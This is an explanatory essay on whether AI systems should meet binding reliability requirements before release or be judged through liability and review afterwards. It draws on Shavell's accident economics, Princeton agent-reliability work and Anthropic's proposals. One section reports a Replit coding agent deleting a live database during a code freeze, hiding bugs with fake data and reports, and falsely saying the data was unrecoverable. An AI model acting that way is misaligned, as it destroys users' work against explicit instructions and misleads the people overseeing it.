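# Reliability Requirements for AI Systems Before Deployment and Safety Review After the Fact

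## What a reliability requirement is and how review after the fact differs

A reliability requirement for an artificial intelligence (AI) system states how dependable the system must be, and what evidence must show it, before anyone may use it. Airliners and nuclear power stations have long faced such requirements, but most ordinary software never has. Companies release it, fix what breaks, and answer to customers, regulators or courts if the damage is bad enough. Developers have carried these habits over to AI systems, yet people now use these systems to advise businesses on the law, pay out refunds and alter databases, where a mistake can do damage before a human has looked at it.

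People disagree about which tradition AI should follow and whether permission should come in stages. Much of the dispute concerns facts: whether anyone can specify reliable behaviour precisely, whether tests can demonstrate it before release, whether test results hold in use, whether investigators and courts act in time, and what drawbacks strict conditions have. The dispute is harder to settle because people often treat accuracy, safety and reliability as the same thing.

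### Reliability, accuracy, safety and dangerous capability

Reliability is how consistently a system does its job under stated conditions of use. The usual measure is a failure rate, the probability of a defined failure per task, request or hour. Average accuracy, the share of test tasks a system gets right, doesn't show whether its failures are predictable. Suppose two AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions with tools) each handle 90% of a firm's invoices correctly. One fails on every invoice in a foreign currency, while the other fails on one invoice in ten with no pattern. The firm can send foreign invoices to a clerk and trust the first agent with the rest. It can't divide the work this way with the second agent, because it can't tell in advance which invoices the agent will get wrong.

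Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue against judging agents by average success alone. One of their examples is a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to advise businesses, which gave ten journalists differing and incorrect answers to the same question. They also tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on a customer-service test and barely any on a test of general assistant work.

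Safety concerns how bad the consequences are. A transcription tool that garbles one word in fifty is unreliable but mostly harmless. A clean-up agent that immediately deletes exactly the files its user selects, without a backup, is very reliable, but someone will eventually select the wrong folder and lose the files in it. Rabanser and colleagues count limits on the severity of failures as one dimension of reliability, following practice in aviation and nuclear power, where a part that fails rarely but catastrophically can be less acceptable than one that fails often but harmlessly. Reliability and safety can still be defined separately, because a requirement can single out severe failures either way.

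A dangerous capability is a model ability that could cause severe harm whether or not the model is reliable. When a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, it has done what its user asked, and making it more reliable would increase the harm. Many rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, address dangerous capabilities. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) classify California's and New York's frontier-model laws under security threats, separately from Colorado's law on biased automated decisions, and criticize news coverage for grouping such different laws together as AI legislation.

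People drafting a requirement also need to consider whether a system is doing the right job, because it can do the wrong one dependably. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay. An employer reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. Even if the forecasts are accurate year after year, they provide no evidence about diligence.

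### The parts of a complete requirement

"The agent must be reliable" is an aspiration. A requirement that someone could enforce looks more like the following rule for a retailer's customer-service agent, with numbers invented for illustration:

> The agent may issue refunds without human approval on English-language requests about orders under $500 if it pays a wrong amount in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these requests, as shown by 3,000 test requests without a wrong payment. The finance department judges the evidence. If the error rate in use rises above the limit, a clerk must again approve every refund.

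A reliability requirement specifies six things: which failures count, how often they may occur, the operating conditions, the evidence needed, who decides whether the system meets the requirement, and what happens if it doesn't.

- Without a defined failure, the vendor can count polite and completed conversations while the retailer counts lost money, and both can report honestly.
- Without a rate, a single wrong refund either condemns the agent or means nothing, and nobody can say which. Aviation regulators in the United States, by contrast, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note.
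- Without operating conditions, the vendor can pass the test on short, tidy requests and later blame a failure on unusual use.
- Without evidence, the rate is only an assertion. An agent that errs once in 1,000 requests and one that errs once in 100 will usually both get through a twenty-minute demonstration.
- Without a named decider, an ambiguous result has no owner, and in practice the team with a launch date to meet will settle it.
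- Without a consequence, an agent that misses the standard goes into service anyway.

An AI system that fails a reliability requirement need not be banned. Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution relying on AI judgements about people should write a Validity Case, which sets out the claim, the evidence for it and the limits of its application. The institution would also specify in advance what happens if the justification fails: a narrower permitted use, more evidence, withdrawal of the claim, or a review of the decisions it affected. Guidance often doesn't specify such consequences. Under the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, organisations should demonstrate validity and reliability before deployment, but following the framework is voluntary.

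A reliability requirement is binding if failing to meet it stops or reverses deployment. A law, a procurement rule, a contract or a company's own policy can make it binding. Rabanser and colleagues suggest an internal policy in which an organisation sets minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a sealed-off pilot into production.

### Review after the fact

Review after the fact examines a system while it is in use or after it has failed. Incident investigators reconstruct a particular failure. Auditors check the records of a working system whether or not anyone has complained. In market surveillance, a public authority checks products already on sale and can order corrections. A recall withdraws a product from its users, which for software may mean forcing an update or removing a feature. Volunteers and public bodies also keep databases of incidents so that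 companies can learn from each other's failures.

Theorists have studied lawsuits longer than any other form of review after the fact. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, distinguishes strict liability, under which whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, from negligence, under which the injurer pays only if they took less care than the court considers due. Courts need much less information under strict liability, because they only have to observe the harm. Under negligence, they must also work out how much care was worth taking and how much the injurer took.

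Liability has features of both approaches. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that it compensates people after a harm, while the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent the harm. The two approaches still differ in four ways.

The most obvious difference is timing. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, observes that authorities ordinarily check compliance with a regulation whether or not harm occurs, whereas courts consider negligence only after harm has occurred. Review after the fact comes too late to undo a death or an election result swung by a fake video.

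The two approaches also place the burden of proof on different parties. Before release, the developer must show that the system meets the standard, and the system stays out of use if the evidence is inconclusive. Once the system is released, it keeps running unless someone shows that something went wrong, and that is usually someone other than the developer. This may account for most of the practical difference between the approaches, since evidence about new AI systems is often inconclusive.

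Evidence about how a system fails improves once people use it. Before deployment, testers can look only for failures that someone has imagined, in settings that someone has built. Investigators can study an actual failure, including the users involved and the logs, but they learn only about failures that occurred and that somebody noticed. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a policy trade-off in which prevention requires officials to predict harms, which invites overbroad rules for a technology with so many uses, while response lets society learn but leaves some people hurt in the meantime.

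The remedy for an unmet condition is refusal, delay or a narrower permission. The developer bears the cost at first, then typically passes it on to customers. Review after the fact leads instead to compensation, repair or withdrawal, and the victim bears the loss until then. Curl and Rozenshtein add that people without lawyers, and large groups whose members each lose a little, may never recover anything.

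### One failure under both approaches

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs code for applications that users describe in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the business-software community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours building a commercial application with the agent and posted about the work daily. On 17 July he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports, according to the timeline in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Soon afterwards the agent deleted the live database, although Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the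 data, but he restored it, Fortune (2025) reports.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion should "never be possible". Read as a requirement, his statement includes two of the six parts. The failure is a destructive command on live data without the user's approval, and the permitted rate is zero. Testing cannot demonstrate a rate of zero, but the system's design can come close if the agent has no means of reaching the live database. In July 2025 the agent could reach it because, by SaaStr's account, development work and the live application shared a single database. A reviewer who asked for a list of everything the agent could write to would have found this without running any tests.

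The rest of the condition would have taken more thought. It would have had to cover a user without an engineering team, sessions lasting days, a freeze in force, and database queries that came back empty, since the deletion followed such queries. It would also have had to require evidence from repeated runs in a copy of that setting. All of this is easier to specify in hindsight. Professional programmers have long kept development and live data apart, so a competent author would probably have required that in advance, but a check for false statements about data recovery is less obvious. Two months before the deletion, Replit (2025) had announced security scans and a way to preview earlier checkpoints of a project, but this general attention to safety had not closed the gap.

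A release requirement could also have been too strict. SaaStr reports that Replit's architecture could not enforce a true code freeze, that the repairs did not seem to change this, and that every competing platform has the same problem. If that is right, requiring an enforceable freeze before release would have kept the whole product category off the market. A rule that covered only live data would have required a design change that Replit announced within days.

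Review after the fact quickly established a good deal. It identified the shared database and showed that the agent's statement about recovery was false. The Stack found that Replit had already written in its quick-start guide that a rollback covers database changes. Masad explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. It is much less clear why the agent issued the command. News outlets repeated its statement that it had "panicked", but a language model produces such explanations on request, and this one had just been wrong about a simple matter of fact. An investigator also couldn't calculate a failure rate from one deletion without knowing how many comparable sessions ended without trouble, which only Replit's logs could show.

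SFist (2025) reports that Replit offered Lemkin a refund, and SaaStr reports that the company made a wider set of fixes within 72 hours of the incident. These included a mode for planning without changing code and the automatic separation of the development and live databases. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* described the separation as a trial version due to reach all users within weeks. According to its current documentation, Replit connects agent sessions to the development database, so later changes there do not directly modify live data.

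Those repairs reached only Replit's customers. The engineer Vanlightly recounts that a few days later a different coding agent, Gemini CLI, deleted another user's files. The public record was also unreliable. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry with a machine-written summary, gives "permanent data loss" as the outcome, although Lemkin had recovered the data. The case is a favourable test of review because the victim had a large audience, the damage was obvious at once, a backup existed, and one company could fix the cause by itself.

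### Shavell's four considerations

The economics of accidents offers a general theory of when such favourable circumstances are likely. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared lawsuits with safety regulation and argued that the choice between them should depend on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether a suit is likely, and what each system costs to run.

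In the notation of Shavell's 2005 survey, x is what a firm spends on care, h is the harm an accident does, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the firm pays h whenever an accident happens, so it faces this same total and has reason to choose the best level without being told to. A regulator with complete information could order the same level. The four considerations describe how practice departs from this ideal.

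An authority can order the right precautions only if it knows what each one costs and how far it lowers p(x), the probability of harm. Under strict liability, the state only has to measure the harm afterwards, and the firm weighs the costs and benefits of precautions itself. The case for liability over regulation is therefore stronger when private parties understand their own activity better than an authority does, and weaker when the authority knows more.

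A firm cannot lose more than it owns. If its assets y are smaller than the harm h, it minimises x + p(x)y instead, where x is its spending on care and p(x) is the probability of harm, and it will normally spend too little on care. Shavell describes a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the firm's expected loss in court is only $1,000. Regulation does not depend on the firm's wealth in this way, though a regulator may need criminal penalties to deter a company with little to lose.

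Doubt about whether anyone will sue has a similar effect. If the injurer has to pay with probability q, its expected payment for an accident is q times h. Victims may not know that an odourless chemical has harmed them, may be unable to trace it to a factory, or may find that a suit costs more than they lost. Courts can in principle correct for this by multiplying damages by 1/q, but they would have to estimate q, and the injurer would have to be able to pay the larger sum. A small chance of suit and a shortage of assets therefore make each other worse.

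Liability is usually cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts and lawyers are needed only when harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid even in quiet years. But each case is expensive. Shavell (2008), in a dictionary entry on *liability for accidents*, cites estimates that the system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. When pollution continuously affects millions of people, separate lawsuits are likely to cost more than the alternatives.

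Shavell's 1984 article concludes that societies broadly follow this logic, leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Particular rules may still be wrong. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell analyses the case where the regulator knows too little about the risk and firms may escape suit or be unable to pay in full. Either liability or regulation can then work better, depending on which problem is worse, and using both is generally better than relying on one.

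## The case for binding conditions before release

In March 2026, five researchers at Princeton University asked the United States government to treat unreliable AI agents as a security problem. They were responding to a request for information from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They expected most replies to discuss hackers and planted backdoors. *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead discusses agents that do damage without being attacked. For example, if an airline's agent approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two, there is a gap in how the airline's policy is enforced.

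The researchers again propose minimum scores on reliability tests that an agent must reach before it goes into production. The minimum would depend on the job, so a chatbot that handles financial transactions would need higher scores than an internal research assistant. Organisations would also repeat the tests at intervals, because an update from the model's provider can make an agent less reliable. The researchers offer these measures as best practice and don't ask for a law.

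### Higher thresholds where nobody checks the output

How reliable an agent must be before release depends mainly on whether a person checks its work. In augmentation, someone reviews and approves the output before it takes effect, as a programmer does with a coding assistant, while in automation the output takes effect without review. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unfit to work alone. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their research, say that reviewed tools get a reliability "discount", while reliability is "non-negotiable" for unattended work.

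How far human review can lower the reliability required of an agent depends on the reviewer. If an agent errs in a share e of cases and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, the share of cases with an uncaught error is e(1 − c). If the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches 95% of its errors, one case in 200 still ends in an error. Reducing that to one in 1,000 would require the reviewer to catch 99%, which is hard for someone approving their hundredth invoice of the day. The Princeton researchers acknowledge that hardly anyone has measured how well people and agents work together on multi-step tasks. A requirement that gives credit for human review should therefore include a test of the agent and the reviewer together.

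Having a person present isn't enough. Jason Lemkin was working with Replit's agent every day when it deleted his database without waiting for his approval. That command was automated, whatever the product was supposed to be. It makes more sense to set reliability thresholds for kinds of action than for whole products.

For autonomous work in areas such as critical infrastructure, the Princeton submission envisages a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% (three to five "nines"). An agent doing 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once a day at the lower rate and about once every hundred days at the higher one. No agent came close to this range in March 2026. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a straight-line projection of their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. A strict threshold would mostly delay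 autonomous agents if the straight-line projection is right, but if the researchers are right, it would keep agents out of the most demanding jobs for much longer unless developers work on reliability directly.

Testing agents one at a time can also miss failures that arise when they work together. Five agents in a chain, each right 99% of the time, would all be right only about 95% of the time if their errors were independent. In practice, one agent may accept another's mistake as fact and build on it, so the reliability threshold has to apply to the whole chain.

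### What Amodei and Anthropic propose

The best-known call for binding conditions comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes mandatory third-party testing under an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, and government power to block or reverse a release. For several years he had supported only transparency laws. He accepted that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, a point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, and that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, which is known as the Collingridge dilemma. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to act on, chiefly because Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much frontier models could help with cyberattacks.

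Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review.

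Anthropic is less definite about how the government should stop a dangerous model, and offers lawmakers several options. An agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrects a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To guard against overreach, lawmakers could make the agency go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The framework does not make a developer wait for approval before deploying a model, whereas an airliner cannot fly until the regulator certifies it. The developer has to produce evidence, but the agency has to find a violation before it can intervene, so part of the burden of proof stays with the government.

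*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) extends the conditions to work inside the laboratory. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the main proposals. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or put one to internal use, and the government could block either step as well as a commercial release. Amodei also wants evaluators with employee-like access, a limit on using new models to build stronger ones, and a slower pace across the industry, though he opposes a complete pause. He argues that self-regulation can't be enough because a single company that defects can endanger the public.

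These proposals would block a model over severe risks: the four in the framework and, in November, other threats to national security. None of them sets a failure rate for ordinary work, so a model that made errors on a tenth of its users' tax returns could pass. There is some overlap with reliability, since evaluators who study loss of control ask whether a model does what its developer intends, and a safeguard meant to refuse requests for help with weapons has a failure rate. But aviation is a better precedent for the Princeton proposal than for Amodei's, because aviation regulators mostly certify that an aircraft will do its job without failing, whereas Amodei worries largely about what people could do with a model that works.

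The case for conditions on ordinary reliability therefore has to rest on more general arguments, not on Anthropic's conclusion alone. These arguments differ in how many systems they cover.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The argument from irreversible harm runs as follows:

1. Some failures cause harm that no later payment or repair can undo.
2. Review after the fact can only compensate, repair or prevent a repeat.
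3. For these failures, only a measure taken before the harm can protect the first victims.
4. A system that could fail in this way should therefore have to meet a condition before release.

Deaths and escaped pathogens are clearly irreversible harms. A deleted database can be restored if there is a backup, so whether a harm is reversible depends on the setting as well as the model. The Princeton researchers think the ability to roll back an agent's actions is especially important in automation. Sometimes a company could require a working undo function instead of a very low failure rate.

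Irreversibility justifies a release condition only in combination with another problem, such as harm larger than the firm's assets or victims who are unlikely to sue. On Shavell's theory, a firm that expects to pay in full for the harm it causes takes proper care even if nobody can reverse that harm. The damage from an engineered pandemic would exceed any company's assets, but a rich company could pay the damages for one fatal dosing error by its chatbot.

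Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance to a patient who dies before a better diagnostic tool becomes available. A rough calculation can weigh the cost of testing and delay against the harm that testing prevents. Let p be the chance that a system has a harmful flaw, d the chance that testing finds it, H the harm it would otherwise do, and r the share of that harm that later repair can undo. Compulsory testing is worthwhile if d × p × (1 − r) × H is larger than the cost of the tests and the delay. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a flaw that would do $5 million of harm, and tests would find it half the time. Testing is then worth $50,000 if none of the harm is reversible, but only $10,000 if repair can undo four-fifths of it, so a $30,000 test programme is worthwhile only in the first case.

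This is a good argument for conditions on agents that can take irreversible actions without approval, but a very weak one for conditions on an assistant that drafts emails for someone else to send.

### One flaw in many copies

A model that misunderstands a refund policy can make mistakes for a million customers, while a clerk with the same misunderstanding makes them at only one desk. Because all copies of the model share the flaw, finding it before release protects every user, and the cost of the test per user falls as the number of users grows. On this argument, widely used systems should have to pass a test before release.

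Copies of an AI system don't always fail together, since the same agent often gives different results on the same task. But a system that handles a million requests a day and fails on one in 1,000 still produces 1,000 failures a day. The total damage depends on how long the problem lasts. Having many copies in use can shorten that time, because a million users will quickly report an obvious fault and the developer can often repair every copy with one update.

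Faults that nobody notices are much worse. If the same system overcharged each of those 1,000 daily customers by $4, 365,000 people would lose a total of $1.46 million in a year, and none would have much reason to sue. Replication can therefore justify a condition even on a low-stakes system if many people use it and its errors are hard to see, but not on a tool that one office built for itself. A test of the shared model will also miss flaws that arise only when a particular customer connects it to other software.

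### What the developer knows

Developers have seen their systems fail in testing, but customers may have seen only a demonstration. A developer with poor results has a reason not to publish them. If release depends on evidence, a developer that withholds its results cannot put the product on the market.

A reliability requirement can make use of what developers know about their own systems, because the authority can set the permitted failure rate and let the developer decide how to reach it. This matters because Shavell favours liability when firms understand their own risks better than the authorities do, which seems to count against binding conditions before release. But the authority can't safely let the developer choose who checks the system. Anthropic warns that companies may shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign highly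 rated ones at random. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI insists that the government must keep the power to act when private evaluators fail.

Developers also lack some relevant knowledge. A retailer that connects a general-purpose model to its refund system understands that setting better than the company that trained the model, so Rabanser and colleagues advise organisations to build their own tests. Publishing test results may be enough when customers can understand them and choose another product. The argument supports a duty to disclose test results for almost any system sold to others. It is strongest as a case for barring release when the people at risk didn't choose the system, such as patients whose hospital bought it.

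### An open decision about acceptable failure

Anyone who releases an imperfect system accepts some rate of failure, even if they never write it down. Setting a threshold requires them to state that rate in advance, so that other people can object to it. This argument applies to every system, but it only shows that companies should publish the rate. The case for making it binding also assumes that a company under pressure to launch would otherwise ignore it, which is plausible but varies from company to company.

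The required number can also be the wrong one. Amodei reports that Anthropic has repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. If a company sets a rigid list of requirements, he writes, the ones that hardly matter may take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A law is much harder to revise than a company's voluntary policy.

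A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico obtained in October 2026, shows how an explicit threshold invites argument. The bill would have let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that this arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. A threshold for intervention can bar the government from acting on risks that fall below it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

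### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells the kind of model that its proposals would regulate, and it had joined the stock market less than two weeks before the November essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, according to a summary of Axios's reporting in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word only because big business created the rules in the first place. The worry is reasonable, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers than a small rival can.

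Amodei replies partly by pointing to what Anthropic has given up. He says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future ones. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic lost by the delay or whether it would have wanted the delay anyway. The terms of the framework are a better reply because outsiders can check them. Its revenue and spending thresholds exempt small companies, and compliance would not shield a developer from lawsuits. Amodei repeats the point about lawsuits in a November passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he says he wants regulation in addition to liability and thinks neither is enough alone. A company that mainly wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for both.

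Hashim suspects Anthropic of the opposite fault, of putting its business interests ahead of its concern for safety in the leaked bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft left out some measures the company would like to see in law. His statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sacks and Hashim could both be right, because a rule can burden a company's competitors and still be too weak to prevent a disaster.

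## The case for judging AI systems by what they do in use

In May 2026 the White House was considering whether AI companies should need government approval before they release their most powerful models. A month earlier Anthropic had held back its Mythos model because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some officials wanted a process like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medicines. Critics of the plan objected mainly that nobody can know enough about an AI system before people use it. They were mostly arguing about dangerous capabilities rather than reliability, but if they are right, their objection also counts against reliability requirements.

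### Tasks, tools and settings that nobody can list

Ion Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that no test can cover everything a general system might do, because people can give it any task, connect it to any tool and use it in any setting. A regulator who relied on tests would have to anticipate every harmful combination, including those with tools built after the system was certified. A customer who can switch just 20 tools on or off can set up the same agent in more than a million ways.

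Stoica would therefore centre oversight on continuous, independent assessment of what systems do in the real world. Obligations would grow with a system's impact, its autonomy and the number of people exposed to it. Companies that monitor their systems in good faith, disclose incidents and repair faults quickly would get some legal protection. Testing and certification would remain as a baseline. He doesn't say whether a system that fails the baseline must stay off the market, so his proposal is compatible with either a fairly strict reliability requirement or none.

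Stoica is a computer science professor at Berkeley and the executive chairman of three companies, Databricks, Anyscale and Arena. Arena ranks AI models by the votes of people who use them, so a legal duty to assess systems in use could bring it business. His remedy therefore deserves a careful look, but people without this interest also support his premise. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), makes the same point about the limits of testing before release.

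### Risk and uncertainty

Other critics start from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. A car insurer faces risk, because it can't say which drivers will crash but can estimate how many will. People face uncertainty when they can imagine the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*.

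Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, applies the distinction to AI. Bronwyn Howell teaches at Victoria University of Wellington and is a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets. She accepts that risk management probably works for older, rule-based AI, but thinks it fails for generative models. In AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), she had set out what it takes to manage a harm: someone must be able to define it, detect it, and design a measure against it that works, rarely misfires and costs less than the harm. Her AEI colleague Daniel Lyons used her argument against the White House plan. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, adds that an official certificate would mislead the public. Their combined argument has five steps:

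1. To prevent a harm by regulation, someone must know what could go wrong and roughly how likely it is.
2. People put generative models to countless uses, and even developers can't explain why a model produces a particular output.
3. Nobody can therefore list all the possible harms in advance, or estimate their probabilities.
4. Tests before release can cover only the harms that people already know about.
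5. A certificate based on those tests gives a false sense of security, so society should concentrate on learning from harm and compensating for it.

This argument is persuasive when applied to a certificate that a model is "safe" in general. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the example of bank stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also distinguish known harms of unknown probability from harms that nobody has imagined, which Lyons treats as one problem. Testers can deliberately look only for the first kind.

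The argument is much weaker against measuring a failure rate for a particular job, because that doesn't require a list of causes. Suppose a retailer draws 3,000 refund requests at random from last month's records, runs its agent on them in a sealed-off copy of the system, and has clerks check the payments. The share of wrong payments estimates the failure rate, whatever caused the errors. This works if the clerks can recognise a wrong payment, the agent stays the same, and next month's requests resemble last month's.

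The same reasoning shows how much the unknown part matters. Let s be the share of requests in use that fall within the tested conditions, f the failure rate on those requests, and g the failure rate on all others. The overall failure rate is then

s × f + (1 − s) × g.

Testing can estimate f but not g. If 98% of requests fall within the tested conditions and the agent fails on one in 1,000 of them, the overall failure rate can't exceed about 2.1%, even if the agent fails on every other request. The retailer can lower that ceiling by having its software send unusual requests to a clerk, and it can cap the damage from each error by limiting the size of refunds. For a chatbot that anyone can use for anything, nobody knows s, so the formula can't provide a useful ceiling.

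Uncertainty therefore defeats a reliability claim that doesn't state operating conditions, but not every claim that does. Howell's recommendations fit this conclusion better than Lyons's do, because she wants rules for specific uses instead of generic ones. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) makes a related distinction between predictive systems, which developers build for a specified task, and generative systems, for which specifying the task is much more complicated. A company that gives a generative model one job, a few tools, and a fixed set of permissions has done some of the missing specification itself.

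Lyons's main example also weakens his argument. He argues that because developers can't predict or eliminate hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact, a government can't certify that a model is safe. But he also cites studies suggesting that newer models hallucinate more often than older ones, a comparison that requires researchers to count hallucinations. Hallucination is a familiar failure, and researchers can measure its rate on a given set of questions. Because developers can't bring that rate down to zero, as Lyons says, a buyer could reasonably insist on a maximum.

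He contrasts AI with drugs, whose chemistry is fixed and whose dangers researchers can measure. The contrast has some merit, because customers alter AI models after approval and connect them to other software, which makes it hard to say which product the authority approved. But the dangers of drugs weren't always so measurable. AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the AI industry, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies research them as a condition of sale. Carpenter and Ezell also think approval fits frontier AI badly at present, but they explicitly decline to call it impossible, because better tests and a more settled industry could improve the fit.

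### Whether uncertainty favours release

Even if nobody can estimate the probabilities for a system, it doesn't follow that the system should go on sale. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, points out that governments already act on rough guesses about pandemics and climate change. Where a catastrophe is possible, he recommends the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this would be far too cautious, because someone can imagine a disaster following from almost any product. Howell also makes an exception and would let authorities stop a release once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. She and Tokson disagree mainly about whether AI has reached that point.

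The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes a better case for waiting. It argues that regulators who wait for evidence can write more precise rules, while premature rules often outlast the reasons for them. ICLE cites work by Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute who advocates "permissionless innovation", on telephone regulation in the 1980s and 1990s, when detailed mandates delayed digital networks and mobile phones. Thierer regards review after the fact as the American tradition in computing. In a newsletter that the advocacy group Encode reposted, he describes the country's regime as "more ex-post and responsive in character".

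ICLE's model for AI is commercial human spaceflight. In 2004 Congress temporarily barred the aviation regulator from making safety rules for the new industry unless a serious incident occurred. Congress later extended the ban, and ICLE credits this restraint with helping the industry grow. Even so, operators needed a licence for each launch and had to meet safety standards that protected the general public. They also told passengers about the dangers in writing, and the passengers consented to them. People harmed by an AI system that others use, such as job applicants it wrongly rejects, usually have not consented to the risk. Waiting also preserves a regulator's options only if the harm done in the meantime is repairable.

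### Lawsuits and insurance under the same uncertainty

Lyons would rely on reputation and lawsuits. Companies know their models best and lose customers when they release a bad one. Courts hold companies responsible for the harms that still occur, and each case adds information about which designs and uses cause injury. Practitioners then use this information to write industry standards. He concedes that the process is slower and messier than licensing.

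His example of reputation at work is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, which no government had ordered. But Anthropic decided this after pre-release testing, so the example shows that a company can impose a condition on itself and offers little evidence on whether it is enough to judge systems by what they do in use.

Uncertainty about AI risks is a problem for lawsuits too. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) opposes special liability rules for AI and favors the general law. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that the only general liability that clearly applies to AI developers currently is negligence, which covers foreseeable risks of injury. If a harm was unforeseeable, the developer wasn't careless and the victim gets no compensation. If it was foreseeable, the developer could probably have tested for it. It is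 hard to argue both that nobody can know enough to set a standard before release and that a court can fairly blame the developer afterward for failing to meet one.

Defenders of liability reasonably answer that a court needs no list of harms in advance, because it applies a general duty of reasonable care to an accident that has already happened. The first accident of a new kind also makes the next one foreseeable, so courts can then expect firms to guard against it, though the first victim may go uncompensated. Strict liability would compensate that victim too, but it would do less for prevention, because in Shavell's model a firm that can't estimate the probability of an accident can't choose the right level of care any better than a regulator can.

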